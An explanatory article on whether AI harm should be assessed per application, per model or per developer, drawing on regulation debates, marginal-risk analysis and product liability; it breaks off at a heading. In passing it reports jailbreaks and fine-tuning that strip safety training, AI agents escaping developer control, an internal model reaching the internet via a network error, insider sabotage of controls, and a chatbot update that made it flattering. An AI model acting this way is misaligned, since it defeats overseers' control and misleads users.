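# Assessing harm from AI: application by application, or as general risk

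## What the disagreement is about

Assessing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) means working out what damage an AI product, or the technology and company behind it, has done or could do. Regulators, courts, safety engineers and AI companies all do this in some form, but they disagree about what to examine. Some judge one product in one setting at a time, much as the law judges a toaster or an advertisement. Others think the largest dangers come from general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and from the companies that build them. They think an assessor should examine what a model or its developer can do, regardless of which products are on sale.

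An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes the disagreement as one about where to intervene. Supporters of governing models argue that action during training and release can reduce the risks of every later use, especially misuse. Critics answer that constraining models does little to prevent harm and hinders useful applications. The essay leans towards the critics' view. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) identifies the same split in American policy, between regulating models and regulating uses, and proposes regulating large developers instead.

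### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage to a person, group, property or institution that has occurred or could occur. Sources differ on which kinds of damage count. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists injury to physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Safety engineers have traditionally considered only physical harm, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025).

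A hazard is a condition or property that can lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose output encodes bias, harming some groups and benefiting others. The pump has a known use, but the model may not have one yet. For "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear which hazardous events engineers should look for.

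Risk is how likely a harm is, taken together with how severe it would be. Perset and Aranda illustrate this with a chemical plant: an explosion is a greater risk if the plant stands in a densely populated area, because more people would suffer. Expected harm puts a number on the same idea. For each possible outcome, multiply its probability *p* by its severity *s*, then add up the results:

Expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

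A hypothetical product that is certain to cost a million people one dollar each has an expected harm of one million dollars. So does a hypothetical model with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing ten billion dollars of damage. An assessor could check the product's figure by surveying users. The model's figure depends on a probability that nobody can determine from a record of past cases, and if the true chance is one in a thousand, the expected harm is ten million dollars.

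### One model, four uses

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model. An advertising agency uses it to write marketing copy, a recruiter uses it to screen CVs, and a third firm builds a companion chatbot on it. The developer also uses the model internally as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to write code and run experiments.

All four uses rely on the same model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. An assessor at the model level can score the model's answers to test whether it writes working malware or rates the same CV lower under a woman's name. These scores apply to all four uses, but they don't show who the recruiter's applicants are or how old the chatbot's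 users are.

A system is the model together with its tools, instructions, filters, permissions and interface, and the four uses involve different systems. The marketing tool might have little more than a style guide. The CV tool reads a database of applications. The chatbot has instructions to play a character and a memory of earlier conversations, and the agent has a login to the company's code and computers. An assessor who examines the system can see what the model has access to and what restricts it.

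Sun and colleagues reviewed 37 academic papers, selected from 896, and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous throughout. They count a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. This includes a small adapter that further training has attached to the model, but excludes the builder's written instructions and any database that the system searches. Filters can be part of the model or not, since engineers train some and write others as rules. Companies' labels don't reliably mark the boundary. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product.

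This distinction has come up in court. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. As Sun and colleagues recount, the court looked instead at how the developers had changed the instructions, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. Both sides accepted that the model could produce such text, but they disagreed about why the app produced it regularly and at scale.

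An application is a system with a particular purpose, which helps the assessor decide what to measure. For the CV tool, the assessor might check whether equally qualified men and women reach the interview at the same rate. For the marketing tool, they might check whether the advertisements make false claims. Neither measure is useful for the companion chatbot, where the assessor would want to know how months of conversation affect its users.

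The deployment context is the users, institution, permissions and safeguards around a system in use. The recruiter may read every CV or only the twenty that the tool ranks highest. An engineer may or may not check the agent's code before it runs. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the same humanoid robot working in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

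An assessor can also examine the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to activities that are not properties of any model, such as protecting algorithmic secrets and watching for insiders who might sabotage the company's internal safety systems. At this level the assessor can see all four uses at once, along with the company's unreleased models. The internal agent is also easiest to find at this level, because nobody buys it and an assessor who starts from products on the market would never come across it.

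Guidance from the US standards agency NIST, quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, covers risks at the level of the model or system and of the application. It adds an "ecosystem" level for risks that extend beyond any single system or organisation.

### The unit and the kind of harm

People often confuse the question of which unit to assess (an application, a model or a developer) with the question of which kind of harm they have in mind. Ordinary harm affects one person or a few, in ways that courts and insurers routinely handle. Aggregate harm is the total of many smaller harms across products, users and time. Catastrophic harm comes from a single event, or a chain of events, that causes mass casualties or very large damage. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set the threshold at mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

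It is easy to see how the questions merged. Engineers who assess products in context, which McDermid and colleagues call "downstream" safety, grew up with failing valves and faulty pumps. The "upstream" work on frontier models grew up with worries about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. So "application" came to suggest ordinary harm, and "model" came to suggest catastrophe. But any unit can go with any kind of harm:

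| Unit assessed | Ordinary harm | Aggregate harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The CV-screening tool rejects a qualified applicant because of her surname | The companion chatbot leaves a small share of a very large number of users lonelier | An AI controller built only to run a chemical reactor lets the pressure rise, and the plant explodes in a crowded district |
| Model | Training takes in someone's personal data without a legal basis | One bias in the model slightly shifts decisions in every product built on it | The model gives a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon |
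| Developer | The internal agent exposes a customer's records to staff who should not see them | The company cuts its abuse monitoring, and a little more fraud gets through each of its products | An insider sabotages the controls on the company's most capable agents |

The reactor controller is narrow AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. It could not write a poem or plan a cyberattack, and a test of general capability would show nothing alarming. It is dangerous because it controls a reactor and people live nearby. Perset and Aranda's definition of an "AI disaster" can cover such a case, because the event must disrupt the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope, but its effects can be "immediate and localised".

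Ordinary harm, such as a breach of privacy, can begin when a model is trained, before anyone uses it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, finding among other things that OpenAI lacked an appropriate legal basis for the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI added disclosures and user rights, the service came back, and the company later received fines totalling €15 million. Sun and colleagues note that the order applied to the service, while the disputed data had already shaped the model's parameters. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated that data. Perset and Aranda give copyright as another example, since training on proprietary material could break the law before anyone deploys the model.

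Aggregate harm is the hardest of the three to detect by studying individual cases. Tens of millions of people now use companion apps, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and a small share of them show signs of growing lonelier and socialising less. If that share were one per cent of twenty million users, it would be 200,000 people, but an assessor who interviewed fifty users might well meet none of them. Perset and Aranda define an incident as an event "or series of events" partly because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

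"Systemic risk" has two meanings in this debate, so people who agree that it deserves more attention may be talking about different things. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for risks that arise from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs. Most of these belong in the aggregate category. The EU AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which is closer to the catastrophic category.

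### From fixed tasks to general-purpose models

For years it hardly mattered whether evaluators assessed a model or its application, because the two were nearly the same thing. To build task-specific AI, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, developers collect examples that each pair an input with the right answer, such as old loan applications marked with whether the loan was repaid. They train a model to reproduce the answers, then test it on examples they held back. Evaluators know from the task what to measure and which inputs to expect, and a second evaluator with the same data can repeat the test. Developer and customer often worked together, so both had a fair idea of what could go wrong.

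Regulators built their tools around systems of this kind, which helped to make decisions about people in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. The systems raised similar worries about fairness, transparency and accountability in each setting, so one set of principles could cover most of them.

General-purpose models are built differently. The developer hides words in a very large body of text and trains the model to fill them in, which is called self-supervision because the answers come from the text itself. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which is also useful for tasks that nobody trained it on. A firm can later fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a smaller set of examples, without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may not know what the firm intends to use it for. Wang and colleagues still class the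 fine-tuned model as general-purpose AI, so the recruiter's CV tool performs a fixed task using a model that isn't limited to that task.

Legislators have had trouble matching their definitions of AI to their requirements. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but it also required disclosure of the owners of the datasets and of the "factors in the data" behind an output. Such disclosure is reasonable to ask for with a credit model that has forty known inputs, but much harder to provide for a model trained on trillions of pieces of data. New York's A6453-B had the opposite problem, as Wang and colleagues point out, because it defined AI in terms of predictions, recommendations and decisions, yet included provisions against the theft of model weights that were plainly meant for generative systems.

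General-purpose models have no task in common, so lawmakers who wanted to regulate the models themselves relied on features that every model has, above all the amount of computing power used in training. Wang and colleagues consider this a poor proxy for danger, as do Ball and Ramakrishnan, but the two groups disagree about what to regulate. Wang and colleagues would generally regulate applications and their consequences, using technical triggers only as a last resort for severe risks that other rules cannot practically reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to companies, perhaps those whose annual spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount.

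## The case for assessing each application

Supporters of judging AI by application often compare it to electric motors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this comparison in late 2023 in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. A motor is a technology that can go into a blender or an electric car. Someone can work out what might go wrong with a blender and what its owner gains from it by examining the blender, but not by examining the motor alone, because almost everything that matters depends on what the motor will drive.

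Ng objected to rules that sort AI models by the computing power used to train them, which he compared to regulating motors by horsepower. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could run a faulty medical device, machinery in a bioweapons lab or an armed drone. Governments therefore regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors.

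In 2024, Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* used the motor analogy again, to oppose California's SB 1047. Ng feared the bill would make developers liable for catastrophic damage that other people did with their models. If the law treated motor makers that way, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. That might prevent some guided bombs, but it would also do away with blenders, electric cars and dialysis machines.

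The comparison contains two claims: nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by studying its motor, and the maker of a general tool can't stop a stranger from misusing it. Ng supported the second by noting that, at the time, no known defence prevented people from fine-tuning the safety training out of an open model, and that "jailbreaks", prompts that get round such training, worked even on closed ones. Better engineering could weaken the second claim without affecting the first.

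Ng wanted rules for AI applications, including strict ones where lives are at stake. He also wanted stricter rules for applications with more users, since a chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100. He thought large platforms should have to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists, who might otherwise learn only by luck that, for example, a simulated girlfriend app was manipulating its users for profit. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* (2024), Ng praised a federal ban on fake product reviews because it regulates an application. The ban lets regulators punish spammers, whom a model can't distinguish from satisfied customers when asked to write a review.

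Ng proposed assessing the risk of a catastrophe by listing the steps it would require, estimating the probability of each and multiplying them. As an illustration, Ng put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at 1 in 1,000, the chance that other AI systems fail to catch it at 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gains the means at 1 in 100. The product is 1 in 10 million over a century. But each probability has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had happened. If the other systems had the same flaw as the first, they might miss it half the time, which would raise the result fifty-fold, to 1 in 200,000. The estimate also starts from "one of the world's top AI systems" rather than a particular application, so Ng's method for the worst cases is a general assessment.

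### What the model cannot see

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that with a few exceptions, a question about safety has no answer until someone specifies a context (*AI safety is not a model property*, 2024).

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. Honest people send emails like that every day. The criminal's version is malicious because of the web page or attachment, but the model receives only a request for a persuasive email.

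Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to write the same email, and ten of them are criminals. If the model refuses everyone, it stops the ten and turns away 9,990 honest users. If it refuses half at random, it stops about five and turns away about 4,995. More training won't help the model tell them apart, because the requests are identical. The recipient's email filter can do better, since it can inspect the link in the message.

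In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor consider giving the model more information about the user. To judge intent, the model might need extensive access to the user's personal data. That would break the basic security rule of giving each component only the access it needs, and it would create a new store of data for attackers to steal. A careful attacker can also split the work into separate requests, such as one to summarise social media profiles and another to draft a message, and combine the results only in their own code.

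The 2024 essay applies the same reasoning to disinformation. According to research it cites, true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy on social media about fifty times as much as false ones did. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could accurately summarise real news stories for someone who then framed them misleadingly.

Narayanan and Kapoor limited the argument mainly to misuse. They thought it applied less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that trick a model with hidden instructions. They also accepted that studying models makes sense when people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. Within misuse they conceded two exceptions: sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

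They had first listed a third exception, sexual images of real people made without their consent, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone consented either. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because the loss to legitimate users is tolerable, whereas a ban on emails would be absurd. This correction is in a footnote, but it matters to the argument. The model is equally unable to recognize misuse in both cases, but blocking all emails would harm legitimate users more. Whether to put a safeguard in the model then depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the legitimate uses it blocks, and the answer may differ between bioweapons and marketing.

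Four recommendations followed. Defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. Assessors should measure how much risk a model adds to what already exists. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, because the answer to whether someone can misuse a model is "always yes". Outsiders should lead the red teaming, because a developer that builds the strongest possible hacking tool from its own model may have to admit that it is selling something dangerous it can't fix.

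The essay also describes an advantage of closed models that its title might obscure. A company that runs a model on its own servers can review hundreds of queries from one account together, perhaps after an attack has come to light, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. The company has information that the model lacks, so it can have some of the missing context long before anything reaches a victim's inbox.

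### Measuring the added risk

The second recommendation drew on a method that Narayanan and Kapoor had just published with a large group of co-authors. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses marginal risk to assess models whose weights anyone can download. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible.

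An assessor first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then establishes how much of this harm already happens and what defences exist. The assessor looks for evidence that the model adds to the harm only after these steps. Finally, the assessor considers how easily defenders could adapt and which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

The harm a model adds depends partly on the defences against it. Suppose criminals send a million phishing emails and filters stop 99 per cent, so 10,000 arrive. A new model lets the criminals send two million. If the filters stay the same, 20,000 arrive, and the model has added 10,000. If the filters improve to 99.5 per cent, 10,000 still arrive, and the model has added none. A test of how well the model writes phishing emails would give the same score in both cases.

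Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. They then worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated detection of software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools on their own systems, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for altered sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models could be tailored to a particular person, needed little skill and ran on a phone or laptop, where no company could enforce its rules.

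The group listed three assumptions behind its finding on software flaws: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By 2026 the last two were in doubt. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills, only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important systems. It warned that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if laboratories released such models carelessly, but it expected defenders to benefit more in the end.

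*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, meaning turning it into a working attack. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, and Epoch AI warns against conflating them. The 2024 analysis had covered only discovery and had warned against lumping different cyber threats together. One of Epoch AI's collaborators argued in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026) that exploitation mostly favours attackers, whereas AI discovery will eventually favour defenders. The collaborator expected 2026 and 2027 to be difficult first, because patches roll out slowly.

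Defenders turned out to need more than access to good tools. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), most attacks use known flaws that organisations haven't yet patched, because patches need testing and installing them can mean switching systems off. Anthropic estimated that Mythos produced a set of working attacks on Windows for about $2,000 each. Axios also reported that some open models were already finding bugs at a similar level. The 2024 judgement was reasonable for the models of its day, but it doesn't carry over to those of 2026.

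The finding on sexual images has held up better, and researchers who prefer to regulate applications now consider such images one of the more likely candidates for a rule about the technology itself.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for unforeseen dangers. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes control from people. The result also depends on the baseline. If ten open models appear in succession and each raises a risk by five per cent over the one before, an assessor who compares each model with its predecessor will judge every increase minor, even though the risk will have grown by 63 per cent in total. The method allows a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, which is the better choice for a series of releases.

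### A poor target for rules

Lawyers and computer scientists have reached similar conclusions by asking what rules a regulator could usefully write. Wang and colleagues identify four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI, all of which make general-purpose models difficult to regulate.

AI's uses have little in common. A model that writes children's stories may produce unsuitable content, one that drafts legal documents may invent cases or leak a client's secrets, and one that writes code may introduce security flaws. A rule covering all three has to leave out the details that make each a concern. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

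Evaluation is also harder without a task to check the model against. Evaluators instead test general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and may learn little from the results about how a particular firm's product will perform. Wang and colleagues use the term "framing trap", taken from earlier work, for judging a technology without considering the people and institutions around it. Someone who tests only the model behind the CV tool and the companion chatbot has to ignore these surroundings or guess at them. Wang and colleagues think SB 1047 is an example of the trap because it called for developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.

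General-purpose models also raise legal issues that rarely concerned a credit-scoring system, including defamation, copyright in a model's output, and the control of biological and nuclear weapons. Copyright lawyers argue over fair use, while arms-control specialists take precautions before they have proof, so a single AI law may not suit either field.

The fourth difference concerns responsibility. One company trains the model, another fine-tunes it, and a third builds the product. American law generally holds the supplier of a component liable if the component was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it. Courts can apply this rule to a brake pad, which doesn't change when it is fitted to a car. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court may struggle to establish whose work caused the harm. Wang and colleagues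 don't conclude that the original developer should escape responsibility. A few companies supply nearly everyone else and control what they release, which gives them considerable power over what happens later.

They use an example from farming to warn about rules that name a technology. European law on genetically modified organisms targeted crops altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for inserting chosen genetic material. Some seed producers instead used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, then selected the plants with commercially useful traits. These crops fell outside the rules, though they may carry comparable or greater risks to food and the environment. An AI rule tied to a particular training method could similarly push developers towards another method that is no safer.

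Wang and colleagues allow technical rules as a last resort, under three conditions. Rules about uses and outcomes must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. And the technical rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. They suggest that requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people might qualify, since the harm is immediate, easy to inflict and hard to undo, although people have so far found ways round such filters.

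Wang and colleagues also discuss engineered pandemics and loss of control over advanced AI, where waiting for harm to occur could be disastrous. Nobody can give these risks a precise probability without past cases, but they think the concern justifies setting some technical rules in advance. This is a large exception, because it covers the risks that supporters of general assessment care about most.

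Where possible, they would rather intervene at other points. They describe a "risk chain", which for a biological weapon runs from a harmful intention through a design and genetic data to a living organism that someone must grow, test and spread. A regulator would identify what makes each step difficult, find out which existing laws depend on that difficulty, and ask whether AI removes it. If a model makes knowledge easier to get but laboratory materials remain scarce, controls on materials still work, though they may fail if the model finds a route that uses ordinary materials. An assessor can't tell whether it will find one without studying what the model can do.

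### Stricter rules or fewer rules

People who agree that AI should be assessed by application can want very different laws. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, calls for strict regulation by use. American agencies already have the powers and expertise for much of it. For example, the consumer finance regulator required lenders that use algorithms to give applicants detailed reasons for refusing credit. Diallo would strengthen consumer and civil rights law generally and hire more specialists, but admits that agencies with overlapping roles could leave gaps.

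Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm known as a16z, also favors assessing AI by application but asks for much less regulation. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) sets out the firm's position. Perault compares AI to a hammer, because the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but has no special rules for making them. Perault argues that fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade are already illegal with or without AI, so prosecutors mainly need training and money to enforce existing law. Any new law, in this view, should address a risk supported by evidence and do more good than harm. Perault also argues that rules on building models would burden start-ups, which can't afford the lawyers that large companies can.

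The firm has a financial interest in this conclusion because it invests in AI companies, and lighter duties on developers would tend to make those investments more valuable. That is a reason to look closely at the step from "regulate uses" to "existing law is mostly enough", which the comparison with hammers doesn't support. The firm's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Diallo, who has no such stake, makes part of the same argument.

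Regulating by use need not mean less regulation, either. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024), Dean Ball drew attention to the claim that use-based rules sound more market-friendly but often apply much more widely. Only a few companies train the most capable models, but schools, banks, clinics and employers all use AI, so a serious attempt to regulate every risky use would affect a great many of them.

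Narayanan and Kapoor don't clearly belong to either camp. *AI as Normal Technology* assigns the main responsibility for accidents to the companies that build and deploy AI, with regulation where market pressure fails. It cites self-driving cars, where Waymo deployed cautiously and succeeded commercially, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. The outcome was worse for social media, partly because researchers still struggle to trace a social harm to a particular feed, whereas there is little doubt about which car was involved in a crash. Assessment by application works best when someone can trace the harm to a specific product.

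The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) takes the new hacking models seriously. It predicts a rough transition and says schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. It still recommends putting most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by testing hospital networks for flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It argues that restricting models would gain a few months at most, because open models follow so closely behind closed ones. But it accepts that evaluating models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

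Other recent supporters have moved towards watching systems in use. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no test before release can cover a tool that doesn't exist yet, and proposes continuous evaluation in real settings, much as society licenses doctors and then investigates their mistakes. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to govern applications through existing law in each industry, but also supports security requirements for training, mandatory reports of serious incidents with internal models, and access for independent testers. Lorica supports these measures because AI agents had recently got out of their developers' control, and in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had exploited a network error to reach the internet. No customer was using that model, so it isn't clear that any industry's law on applications would have applied.

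### Useless or insufficient?

Advocates of assessing applications show convincingly that a model's test results can't establish whether a product is safe. Some of their slogans imply that such tests are pointless, but the main advocates don't believe this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that red teaming and safety training were not useless, and in 2025 that safety training had reduced harmful and biased outputs and made attacks somewhat harder for casual attackers. O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), therefore contradicts the title of their essay more than its contents.

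Ng's motor analogy doesn't support the stronger claim either. A motor that overheats will do so in a blender or a dialysis machine, so it makes sense to find the fault at the factory, before it reaches hundreds of products. The law on components already reflects this by holding suppliers liable for defective parts. A model can have similar faults. McDermid and colleagues list the ability to evade human control among the things that "upstream" assessment looks for, and that ability could carry over into many of the systems built on a model that has it.

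The email example is strongest where an honest request and a criminal one look the same. It is weaker where the request reveals its purpose, and weaker again when an agent carries out the whole job. An agent that has picked the target, written the message and logged in with the stolen password has access to most of the evidence of the attack, while a model that drafts one email does not. Attackers can still divide the work among separate accounts, but doing so takes skill and time, and assessors can measure how much.

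Model tests can also help rule out harms. Ng conceded that a large motor can do damage that a small one can't. If a model fails at every stage of writing a working cyberattack, even after skilled testers have fine-tuned it and given it good tools, assessors have some reason to worry less about that attack in all the model's applications. If it succeeds, they still need to know what defenses it would face. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated networks used in the tests carried no penalty for setting off security alerts. UK AISI planned to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to later tests, which would build some of the deployment context into the assessment of the model.

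## How the harm from a single AI product is assessed

Engineers, courts and consumer regulators were judging single products long before anyone sold AI, and they now apply the same methods to it. Before a product goes on sale, engineers look for ways it could hurt someone. Courts usually get involved after an injury, to decide whether the maker should pay. Regulators who oversee marketing examine what a seller tells people and how it influences them, and they can act before anyone has proved an injury.

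### Hazard analysis

An engineer begins with the product's intended purpose, which the maker declares, and the conditions in which the product has to work. Makers of medical devices follow an international standard for this, ISO 14971, and other industries have similar standards. Engineers of self-driving cars call these conditions the "operational design domain", which might cover certain roads, speeds and weather. A car that is safe on a dry motorway at noon may be dangerous on an icy lane at night, so a claim that it is safe means little unless the maker specifies the conditions.

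The maker of the companion chatbot in the earlier example might intend it for adults who want company, not for therapy. The engineers would list hazards, such as the chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, agreeing with a delusion, or showing private conversations to anyone who picks up the user's phone. They would also list foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker doesn't intend but ought to expect. For example, teenagers will lie about their age, and some lonely adults will treat the chatbot as a therapist regardless of its terms of service.

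Foreseeable misuse of a product can matter more than the maker's instructions. Tesla told drivers who used its Autopilot system to keep their attention on the road, and many did not. In April 2024 the American road safety agency, NHTSA, reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the software's checks on drivers, and the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

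The engineers then rate each hazard by severity and probability, often on a grid. The probabilities are hard to estimate for a new product. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, and the maker first tests it on 20,000 people. The chance of seeing at least one case is about 2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than one in a million, the maker would need about three million people to use the chatbot without a single case. Few companies could run such a trial before release, so early ratings rely on expert judgement and records from similar products.

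Engineers next choose safeguards in a set order of preference. Their first choice is to design the hazard out, for instance by removing romantic role-play from any account whose owner has not proved to be an adult. If that isn't possible, they add a barrier, such as a detector that recognises a crisis and directs the user to a helpline. Warnings come last because they work only on people who read and obey them. The engineers then rate the hazards again with the safeguards in place, since a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, a detector that abruptly ends the conversation may leave a desperate person alone.

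In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull over to the kerb. The car did so and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, but Cruise's engineers had not provided for a person under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

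That kind of discovery is why products are monitored after sale, through complaints, incident reports and recalls. AI products need more monitoring than most because they can change after people start using them. A chatbot can change overnight when its maker rewrites its instructions or the supplier replaces the model, as ChatGPT's users found in 2025 when an update made it excessively flattering. Some of the old ratings no longer hold after a change like that.

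This kind of assessment suits a syringe pump better than a chatbot. Engineers can work through a pump's limited number of settings, but a chatbot accepts any sentences in any order over months, so its makers can only sort situations into broad types and test samples of each. Narrowing the chatbot's purpose helps. An engineer can describe the operating conditions of a chatbot that only answers questions about train times, but can describe hardly any for a companion chatbot that will discuss anything.

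### Defects, warnings and causes

A court in a product liability case starts with an injury and traces it back to its cause. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so details vary, but most states apply strict liability, under which a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the company took all reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence law, the injured person has to show that the company was careless. Software cases are mostly about design defects, which are flaws in a product's design that make it unreasonably dangerous, because a design flaw appears in every copy.

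Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or foreseeable use. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose teenage son died by suicide, rely on this test. California's courts reserve it for products that jurors understand from everyday experience. Ordinary consumers expect brakes to work at a red light, but it is harder to say what they expect of a chatbot in the fifth month of an intimate conversation.

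Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. Many states require the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design. In California, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

In an invented example, a chatbot has 5 million users, and a safeguard that detects users in crisis would cost $2 million a year. Each year the safeguard would prevent a $1 million injury for one user in a million, or $5 million of harm in total.

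Injuries averted = 5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5 a year

Harm averted = 5 × $1,000,000 = $5 million a year

The safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm, so a company that left it out would have trouble defending the design. The court compares the chatbot with a safer version of the same product. Users would keep nearly all of their $500 million worth of enjoyment with the safeguard in place, so showing that they enjoy the chatbot that much would not help the company.

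The result depends heavily on numbers that the parties will dispute. If the safeguard also interrupted two million harmless conversations a year, and each interruption cost the user $2 in annoyance and lost time, its full cost would be $6 million, more than the value of the harm it would prevent. If the injury rate were one in five million, the safeguard would prevent only $1 million in harm. Jurors don't usually use a formula like this, but lawyers and expert witnesses argue over the same quantities.

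A product with a sound design can still be defective if the maker fails to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. The injured person has to show that a warning would have made a difference, which is difficult if they ignored the warnings they did get.

Causation comes next and has two parts. The defect must have been necessary for the injury to happen, and the two must be closely enough connected for the law to hold the maker responsible. Both parts are hard to prove in chatbot cases. Many of the people harmed were already ill or unhappy, so the company can argue that they would have come to harm anyway. When the harm comes from a suicide or a shooting, courts have often treated that deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. OpenAI makes this argument in a federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable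 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

Most AI products contain a model from another company, so the rule on component suppliers is relevant. A supplier is liable for defects in the component itself. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in integrating the component into the product's design and that integration caused the defect that did the harm. Courts have interpreted "substantial" fairly strictly. A federal court in Florida found that a seat manufacturer had not played a substantial role merely by working with the carmaker Saturn on the design of the seats, since most components have to suit the finished product. By analogy, a developer that provides the same model to every customer would have a better defence than one that helps a customer tune it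 for teenagers.

### Claims and persuasion

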